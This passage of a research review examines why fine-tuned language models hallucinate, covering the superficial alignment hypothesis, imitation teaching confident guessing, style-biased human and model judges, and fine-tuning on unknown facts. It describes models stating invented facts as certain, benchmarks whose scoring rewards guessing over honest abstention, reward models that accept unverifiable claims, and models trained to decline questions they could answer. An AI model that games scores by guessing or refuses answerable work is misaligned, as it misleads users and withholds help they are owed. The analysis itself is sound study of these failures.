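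An exact-match score is therefore roughly $k \times m$, where $k$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly and $m$ is the share of those correct answers that use the listed wording. (Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. It did so once in 239 cases in the same study.) Training a model to chat could lower the score by reducing $m$ without changing $k$.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's InstructGPT on 301 of the questions. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 12.6% by exact match, but human judges, who could use a search engine, found 71.4% of its answers correct. So only about 18% of its correct answers had the listed wording. When the prompt included 64 sample questions with short answers, the exact-match score rose to 33.9% but the human score rose only to 75.8%,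 so most of the apparent improvement was in the wording.

In Gudibande and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter model could have fallen from 17% to 10% without losing any knowledge if $m$ fell by about two-fifths. For the larger model, $m$ would only have had to fall by a quarter. Both falls are easy to believe. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness*, exact match rejected 78% of the answers that people judged correct from four instruction-following models, one of them a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, most commonly because the answers were more elaborate than the listed ones. Those models were given passages from Wikipedia, which affects how often they were right but shouldn't much affect how wordy they were. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) adds that small models often struggle to keep to a strict answer format even when they have the knowledge. The format could account for the entire drop,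 but we can't tell whether it did, because Gudibande and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the answers by their meaning.

The gain after targeted imitation has a similar explanation. When Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the 6,000 examples, they told it to keep the answers to "just a few words". A model trained on them would learn to answer in the form that the scorer accepts. Meta had tested the same two base models on Natural Questions with different numbers of sample questions in the prompt, and *LLaMA* reports these exact-match scores:

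| LLaMA model | No samples | 5 samples | 64 samples | Gudibande and colleagues' targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16.8% | 22.0% | 26.1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 20.1% | 28.1% | 31.9% | 27% |

Five samples in a prompt did about as much as training on 6,000 examples. The superficial view would predict this, since it holds that the targeted training mostly helped the models give answers they already had. With 64 samples, the untrained 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly above the 31% that Gudibande and colleagues report for ChatGPT, but this doesn't mean it knew as much as ChatGPT.

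ChatGPT's score may not be comparable with the base models' scores. According to the paper's text, all the models received three sample questions, but according to the caption of the results table, they received none. The base models' scores match Meta's results without samples. ChatGPT's 31% looks more like a score with samples, since Kamalloo and colleagues report that InstructGPT scored 14.6% without them and 29.9% with them on the full test. If so, part of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT also came from the format of the answers.

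The finding that broad imitation added no knowledge is better supported than the finding that it removed some. The imitation models also didn't improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where a wordy style matters much less.

### Why the raters missed the errors

Gudibande and colleagues give an example of how a wrong answer can look like a correct one. They asked ChatGPT and their best imitator how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm for reinforcement learning. Both answers contain an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer correctly describes actor-critic methods as adding a critic, a second network that estimates how good a situation is. According to the imitator's answer, REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action. In fact REINFORCE has no critic, and the rest of the imitator's list is just as wrong. A reader who doesn't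 know the field can only tell which answer is correct by looking things up, and crowd workers who choose by overall quality have little reason to do that.

This is also a problem for *LIMA*, because its main evidence is the preference of crowd workers, and Gudibande and colleagues obtained similar preferences for models that did badly on facts. Both studies repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, and its preferences broadly matched the workers', but this is useful confirmation only if GPT-4 doesn't share the workers' weaknesses.

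More recent studies have measured how much presentation sways human readers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the other features and the models' identities constant. An answer had 11% higher odds of winning if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival. The same difference in length gave 8.3% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary 16.8%. These effects are modest, since 11% higher odds turn an even contest into one that the answer wins 52.6% of the time. But adjusting for all the features together moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places in the rankings.

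*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a much stronger effect, with the longer answer winning 72% of 999 decisive votes, but it doesn't account for the possibility that better models also write more. Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't show that their adjusted rankings agreed any better with independent tests of capability, so some of the apparent bias may be a sensible preference for fuller answers. Neither study checked whether the winning answers were true.

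*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature to separate style from content. A language model rewrote an answer, for example by making it longer or turning its prose into a list, and then rewrote it back, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair, as did three language models and four reward models, which score answers during later training.

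Across length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the human readers' choices had a slightly negative correlation (−0.12) with the amount of the feature, while a strong reward model's choices had a positive one (+0.36). These readers might do worse on ordinary answers, where padding is harder to spot because there is no shorter version to compare. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. They often favored an answer with many vague claims over one with a few specific claims, and they preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the data used to train them, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it.

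Other comparisons of human and model judges had similar results, but with smaller samples or less control. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used just 30 pairs of answers. Four of the five language models it tested chose the answer with headings and bold text 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, and GPT-4o was the exception. But in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times, and in 248 of those cases it chose a long answer over the concise one.

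There is less evidence about confidence. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes tests for judges that favor assertive wording, citations, or specific details such as numbers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) instructs its judges to ignore how certain an author sounds, and one of its prompts includes the line "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong." An invented biography also has plenty of citations and precise numbers, so a model judge that rewards them will give high marks to the answers that most need checking.

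Exact match is too strict with long answers, but model judges can miss factual errors in them, even when checking for such errors. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT that contained claims unsupported by any source. When InstructGPT judged these answers with the listed answer provided, it accepted 30 of them, while GPT-4 accepted 9.

### Defining what is superficial

Preference ratings can't settle whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is true, and its wording is also a problem. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early critique, calls the hypothesis vague and criticizes the corollary instead, pointing out that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark results. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, similarly complain that nobody had defined "knowledge",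 "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats".

The chat model that worked out the price of the pastries step by step used a format that a base model could learn from a few examples. But a model that sets out the steps also gets more sums right. Some people will count this as a new capability, while others will say that the model could always do the sums if it wrote out the steps, so fine-tuning added only a format.

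Critics have mostly taken the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples. According to *EvoLM* (2025), Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that performance instead keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, much as it does with more pre-training. This counts against the critics' prediction, but it is less clear that it counts against the hypothesis itself, since a model might need many examples to make full use of what it learned in pre-training.

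Chen and colleagues, who retrained only a base model's last layer to match its chat version, offered a definition that they could measure. They call knowledge superficial if a base model can acquire it in this way, while the parts that combine information from different words stay fixed. They then tested how much of the improvement in Llama 2's chat version came across:

| Model | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
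|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Base fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Base with new last layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

Over both sizes, the new last layer recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% on TruthfulQA, where an answer had to be true and informative. It also recovered all of the improvement in avoiding toxic and unsafe answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up much but not all of alignment.

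The TruthfulQA columns support the hypothesis less strongly than they appear to, because avoiding popular misconceptions is different from recalling obscure facts. The larger base model scored 11 points lower than the smaller one, although it very probably knows more. The URIAL prompt more than doubled the larger model's score without changing any weights, so the score depends heavily on how a model expresses itself. The last layer also has many weights to train. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that layer has about 131 million weights, many more than a typical LoRA.

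Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to tie superficiality to the last layer. They measure information instead. Suppose that someone has a model with weights $\theta$ and wants it to reach a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that gets there:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

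The model's size doesn't count towards the program's length, so that length is mostly the compressed size of what is added to the model, whether a prompt, a set of training examples or some LoRA weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones, each of which gives an upper limit on the shortest program's length.

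A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, whereas none of the base models tested scored above 29.6% without help. A program of about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. These gains depended on pre-training. When the 7-billion-parameter model started from random weights, no program tried got it above 1.1% in mathematics, compared with 67.6% from the pre-trained weights.

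Other programs were large. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this kind of result to answer Raghavendra's, arguing that a model may need very little added information to score well but a great deal to gain the last few points. Their definition doesn't specify how long a "short" program can be or how high a "high" score must be, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree and it's hard to say what result would refute it.

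None of their tasks was factual recall, but the same reasoning works there. Any fact the model lacks has to be in the program. A birth date in a known century takes at least $\log_2 36{,}525$, or about 15 bits, so a 545-byte program can hold fewer than 300 dates, even without names. If a short program improves far more answers than it could hold, the model must have had those answers already. Meta's results with five sample questions are an example. If the test had the usual 3,610 questions, the samples gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA about 190 more correct answers and the larger model about 290 more, which is more than five questions and answers could contain.

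### What the view predicts

If fine-tuning passes on only manner, a fine-tuned model should write answers that look much better but have the same knowledge as its base model. More imitative data should improve its style up to a point but add hardly any knowledge, while a better base model should improve both. Gudibande and colleagues found this pattern with up to 150 million tokens of imitative data. Developers now train on far more teacher output, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

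The view can also explain some false statements, such as the invented career of Maja Jager. A model that has learned to write long answers will make more false claims than one that stops after a sentence, even if both have the same knowledge.

The view can't by itself explain why a model would get a simple question wrong after fine-tuning when it could answer it before. Lin and colleagues asked two versions of Mistral 7B whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The base model, with the URIAL prompt, correctly answered that the company was now called Meta. The official chat version, which Mistral's developers had made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning, replied, "No, Facebook did not change its name." That reply is one short sentence, so the error didn't come from having to fill a long format, and a lenient scorer would also mark it wrong. Lin and colleagues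 attribute the error to forgetting, but this is only one question, and the two prompts were different. Gudibande and colleagues, who otherwise hold that fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge largely unchanged, warn that training a model to imitate a more knowledgeable one may also teach it to guess.

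## The view that copying unfamiliar answers teaches guessing

The warning from Gudibande and colleagues restates an argument older than ChatGPT. Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, made it in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behavior cloning trains a system to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavior cloning in which the actions are answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chat models in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder reported. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, then explained and extended it in an essay, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

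### From a true answer to a habit of guessing

Schulman pictured a base model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use it. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to look it up and state it. But if an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the base model has no record of *Solo*, training still pushes it to produce a title. The people who write training answers can't avoid such cases, because they don't know which facts the model has. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the answers, so Schulman expected small models trained this way, as Alpaca was, to hallucinate more.

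The next step concerns the loss. A model that lacks a fact gets a lower loss by guessing in the writer's confident manner than by admitting ignorance, and Gao gives the reason in one line of probability:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $x$ is an answer, $h$ is the information the writer had and the model lacks, and $P(h)$ is the probability the model gives to each possibility for $h$. Suppose the question is when an athlete was born, and the model gives ten years equal probability. The writer has looked up the year and will state it, whichever year it is. The best prediction of such answers therefore gives each of the ten years a probability of one in ten, and gives almost no probability to "around 1990" or "I don't know". When the model answers, it picks a year, states it as flatly as the writer would, and is wrong nine times out of ten. Gao describes this as the model guessing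 the missing information and then acting as if it had observed it.

The uncertainty remains, and repeating a question can reveal it even when a single answer doesn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

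The argument also holds only if the guessing spreads to new questions. Goldberg points out that a model might just memorize the title *Solo*, which would do no harm and little good. But developers fine-tune on thousands of questions so that the model will answer millions of others. A model trained to give a title it doesn't know learns to supply something that sounds like a title, and it does the same on new questions. Zhang and Wu's finding that models learn style faster than facts makes this step plausible.

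One objection in the comments under Goldberg's essay was that OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model or after reinforcement learning. But that count came from tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from a text in the prompt. Goldberg had excluded such tasks, along with creative writing, and limited the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge.

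The other objection was that full fine-tuning also updates stored facts, so a model trained on the Han Solo question might learn the answer. If so, it would be right about that film, but this wouldn't help with films the training set never mentions, and users will mostly ask about those.

Conversely, Gao expects a model that knows more than the person it imitates to behave as if it knew less, for instance by asking for information it doesn't need. A chat model would withhold answers. In Goldberg's example, a student model trained on a teacher's refusals may learn to decline questions it could have answered. Gao considers this the less dangerous error, though it can make a model look less capable than it is. A model can learn both errors from the same writer, who may know more than the model about archery and less about chemistry.

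### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a prediction that they could test. A fine-tuning example is unfamiliar, in their terms, if the base model does badly on its question when given a few sample questions and answers first. The base model's stored associations give training little to work with on such examples, so it can't easily learn the right answer to each. It can still lower its total loss on them by learning one "blind guess", the distribution of answers that does best over all the unfamiliar examples, whatever the question:

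$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\, D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i).$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target answer (or, in reinforcement learning, its reward), and $L$ is the loss. The question $x_i$ does not appear inside $L$, so the guess does not depend on it. For supervised fine-tuning, the solution is the mix of target answers among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model's answers would drift towards this mix as test questions became less familiar.

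They tested this first on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the familiar questions had evenly spread letters, but half of the unfamiliar ones had the target B and half had C. For a model that can't tell which of the unfamiliar questions have which letter, the average loss on them is

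$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(\text{B}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(\text{C}).$$

A uniform guess gives each letter a probability of 1/4 and has a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Giving B and C a probability of 1/2 each lowers the loss to its minimum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Favouring either of them raises the loss. With 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C, for example, it is 1.20.

Both models behaved as the calculation predicts. On familiar test questions, they gave the most probability to the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model with evenly spread targets moved towards a uniform guess, and the other moved towards splitting its probability equally between B and C, even on questions whose correct answer was A or D. The effect appeared even though the "unfamiliar" set included questions that the base model would often have got right, since an example counted as unfamiliar if the base model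 gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%.

The second test used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Here an example was unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. Kang and colleagues trained three models on the same questions with different labels:

| Labels in the training data | Familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
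|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | Mostly correct | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions | Mostly correct | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" on the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mix of answers and "I don't know" | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar ones |

The random labels are the important control. Kang and colleagues gave two of the models the same number of "I don't know" examples, so exposure to the phrase can't explain why only one of them reserved it for hard questions. If 40% of the labels were "I don't know", for example, a model trained on the random version would refuse about 40% of the time whether or not it knew the answer. The random version also gives some support to the argument about withholding, because some of its "I don't know" labels fell on questions that the base model could answer,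 and the resulting model declined familiar questions too.

These experiments support the central claim better than anything Gao, Schulman or Goldberg offered, because the model and the questions stayed the same and only the targets changed. They are less informative about the second early objection, because Kang and colleagues used LoRA for every model, and a model may learn more of the unfamiliar answers in full fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues also accept that most real questions are partly familiar and that their account doesn't describe such questions well.

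The invented biography of Maja Jager was a partly informed guess. The model made her Scandinavian, as her name suggests, and dated her breakthrough to 2013, the year of her world title, though the date may be chance. Gao's formula describes this case better than "blind guess" does, because $P(h)$ can reflect every clue in the question while the model still guesses the rest.

The theory also implies that a detailed, accurate training answer can be worse than a brief one. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a motor car in Great Britain. A target answer could give her birthplace and where she lived, or it could just say that she died in a motor accident. In their illustration, a model trained on the more detailed answers describes Edith Wilson as the wife of Lyndon Johnson (she was married to Woodrow Wilson),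 while one trained on the briefer answers says only that she was a former first lady. Experiments that vary the share of familiar claims in the training data test this implication more directly.

### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the model has no target answer to copy, and the blind guess becomes whichever behavior earns the most reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining, meaning choosing a fifth option on MMLU or replying "I don't know" on TriviaQA. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

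$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 | Better choice if abstaining earns −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | abstain | no difference |
| 25% | −1.75 | abstain | answer |
| 60% | 0 | no difference | answer |
| 80% | +1 | answer | answer |

If abstaining earns a reward of 0, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 60% confident. If abstaining earns −3, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining, even for a model that picks one of four letters at random. Accordingly, as questions became less familiar, the trained models that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more randomly, while those that lost nothing abstained more often.

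Goldberg had pointed out that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with models that had already learned to abstain during supervised fine-tuning, 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning then only had to teach them when to abstain.

Most tests of language models have the same structure as the reward that encourages guessing. Adding 3 to each of the rewards +2, −3 and −3 and dividing by 5 gives 1, 0 and 0, the usual marks for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a blank. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under such a scheme, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit,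 but its scale might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented facts.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and would be right on a quarter of the rest if it guessed. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest and 70 if it guesses, although guessing adds 30 false answers. A developer who wants a high place on a leaderboard will choose the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive is why hallucinations persist after years of work on them. They don't present an experiment in which choosing models by such scores made the models guess more.

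Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.6$, the penalty is 1.5 points, so the scores are half of Kang and colleagues' +2, −3 and 0. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3), and the guesser in the example falls from 70 points to −20 while the honest model stays at 60.

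This also qualifies Gao's hope that reinforcement learning would make models calibrated, so that their confidence matches how often they are right. Gao reasoned that consistently over- or underconfident models earn less reward. But Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning discourages guessing depends on which behavior it rewards.

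Some of the errors arise before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will make errors about arbitrary facts even if its training text contains no mistakes. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Fine-tuning can still change whether the model guesses at a birthday or says that it doesn't know it.

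### Reward models that guess

An automatic check can mark a trivia answer, but checking every claim in a biography is slow and expensive. So developers often train a reward model to predict an answer's accuracy score. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct and found that these models make blind guesses too. When the unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers, the reward model rated unfamiliar answers as correct, including the wrong ones. When those examples were all wrong, it rated unfamiliar answers as wrong.

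The first of these errors does more harm, because a reward model that accepts claims it can't evaluate will reward the chat model for inventing facts. A developer could easily train such a reward model by accident. If GPT-3.5 writes the training answers for a smaller reward model, many of them will contain true claims that are unfamiliar to it, and it will learn that unfamiliar claims tend to be true.

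Kang and colleagues' solution was to have the same base model write those answers. Where it lacks knowledge, most of its claims are false, so unfamiliar claims mostly come with low scores. They call the result a conservative reward model. They compared it with a standard one, trained on GPT-3.5's answers, by using each to train Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries. Both learned from FActScore's verdicts, with +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim was worth including if it was more than 60% likely to be true. The factual precision of the resulting models was as follows:

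| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | With the standard reward model | With the conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The chat model trained with the conservative reward model made at least as many true claims as the one with supervised fine-tuning only, and far fewer false ones, so its higher precision did not come just from giving less information. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The other model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is right about the puppets but wrong about the format.

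The size of the gain is less certain. Kang and colleagues used FActScore both to label the reward models' training data and to score the final answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning what FActScore accepts. The conservative reward model also had an advantage because its training text was much like the text it later scored, whereas the standard one was trained only on GPT-3.5's writing. Kang and colleagues call these tasks long-form, but the supervised models were trained on the first sentence of Wikipedia entries, and a four-paragraph biography gives a model many more chances to guess.

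### Whether models can tell what they know

The main objection to this view is that models have usable signals of their own uncertainty, so they shouldn't have to guess blindly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for this objection in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They put 1,000 obscure questions with four options each to four chat models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3, and recorded the probability each model gave its choice. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. The models tended to decline the questions on which they had been less confident, and confidence had about ten times as much effect as the other explanations tested, such as the question's subject and wording.

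Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They averaged the model's internal activity over 25 questions that it answered with high confidence, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to its activity on new questions. The model then abstained less often. Subtracting the difference instead made it abstain more often, so the confidence signal helps cause the decision to abstain.

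The view that imitation teaches guessing is compatible with models being able to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues' models must have had this ability, because they learned to keep "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions. Schulman also thought that models could estimate whether they knew the answer to a simple question. On this view, training on confident answers doesn't connect that estimate to what the model writes.

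Kumaran and colleagues' procedure suggests that the connection is weak unless the prompt encourages caution. Their prompt warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one, and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A user asking for a biography gives no such warning. Even with this prompt, a fifth model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, declined only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Similarly, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models that write out their reasoning often give a definite answer even when they express doubt in their reasoning.

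Telling a model how confident it must be before answering does not ensure that it abstains accordingly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds into the prompts of 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

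The models were responding to the offer of a phrase and hardly at all to the threshold. They must also have declined many questions they could have answered, because they got between 35% and 61% right when they had to answer. Even when Moon told them how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Larger models do better at this. In a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

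Fine-tuning can teach a model to express its uncertainty. A model may give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, yet word each one as if it were certain. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) collect a model's own answers, add hedges that reflect how much those answers vary, and fine-tune the model on the result. Its wording then reflects its uncertainty, while its answers stay much the same. This is still supervised fine-tuning on target answers, so imitation doesn't have to teach guessing. Imitation teaches guessing when the targets express the confidence of a writer whose knowledge differs from the model's.

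Some false answers don't come from missing knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two scientists equally well except for one decisive fact. One described a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity, with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. A model may still choose Einstein because its training text links him strongly to the theory. Over 2,925 questions, models from four leading developers chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time, and in many of these cases they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the Mistral chat model's error about Facebook's parent company, either.

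## The view that training on new answers disturbs stored facts

The Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, but its chat version answered that it had not. A third view attributes such errors to how models store facts. Many facts share the same weights, so adjusting those weights to make a new answer more likely also changes the answers to other questions, including some that the model used to get right.

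Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarize earlier research on how models store facts. An early layer of the network gathers the parts of a person's name. Feed-forward layers, which process one token position at a time, then act as a kind of lookup table, retrieving what the model associates with that name. A later layer picks out the detail the question asks for. When Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned them on new people, the associations in the feed-forward layers quickly became corrupted. These models had only about 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies, so the result shows that the damage can happen, but not how much to expect in a chat model.

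If imitation only teaches a model to guess, the model should go wrong on unfamiliar questions but still do well on familiar ones, as Kang and colleagues' models did. If learning new facts disturbs stored ones, the model should also start to miss familiar questions, even when a one-word answer would do, and miss more of them as it learns more of the new facts.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

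To test this, a researcher has to establish what the base model knew before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did so for about 80,000 short questions from EntityQuestions, a collection built on the public database Wikidata. Their base model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They put each question to it ten times, each time after a different set of four sample questions and answers. Every time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers drawn at random from its probabilities, which makes 170 answers to each question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

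| Category | The base model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right all ten times | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right some of the time | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but at least one random answer right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
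| Unknown | All 170 answers wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

This test of ignorance is much stricter than the one Kang and colleagues used, which required only seven misses in twelve attempts. It also seems to work, since none of the models that Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on a single category or on the natural mix got more than 3.2% of the held-out unknown questions right.

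They next built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same mix of 12 kinds of question, and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They used full fine-tuning, with up to 50 passes through each set. The people, places and things in the training questions and answers did not appear in the test questions, so the training could not supply any of the test answers. If one model scored lower than another, it was therefore making poorer use of the facts stored in the base model.

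### What happened as the model learned the new facts

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly, which agrees with Zhang and Wu's finding that facts take much longer to learn than style. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set barely changed accuracy at that point. With more passes the model learned the unknown examples too, and accuracy fell. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

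The damage is clearest in the model that trained on unknown facts alone. The last column shows a model that trained for just as long on highly known facts:

| Test questions | Unknown facts only, at the peak | Unknown facts only, after 50 passes | Highly known facts only, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% | 58.8% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
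| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

The test included 2,464 highly known questions, so between its peak and the end of training the model lost the right answer to about 980 questions that the base model had got right every time. Long training cannot be the whole reason, because the model in the last column trained for just as long and lost almost nothing. The answer format cannot be the whole reason either. It made Gudibande and colleagues' exact-match scores hard to interpret, but although Gekhman and colleagues also scored by exact match, all their training answers had the same short form as the test answers.

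They summarized the results of all their training sets, measured after every pass, in a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The linear fit predicts a score of 44.2% for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and 28.6% for one that has learned a set of only unknown facts. The measured score in the second case was 25.8%, so the fit is only approximate, but it explains 86% of the variation. In this fit, the score depends on how many unknown facts the model has learned, not how many it has seen.

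Early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks, helps because the model has not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues warn that this may work less well for a chat model, which trains on many tasks at once, because the best stopping point for one task may be too late for another. Developers can instead remove the unknown facts before training. When the training set contained only known facts, 50 passes over it hardly reduced accuracy. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 followed the same principle by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pre-training.

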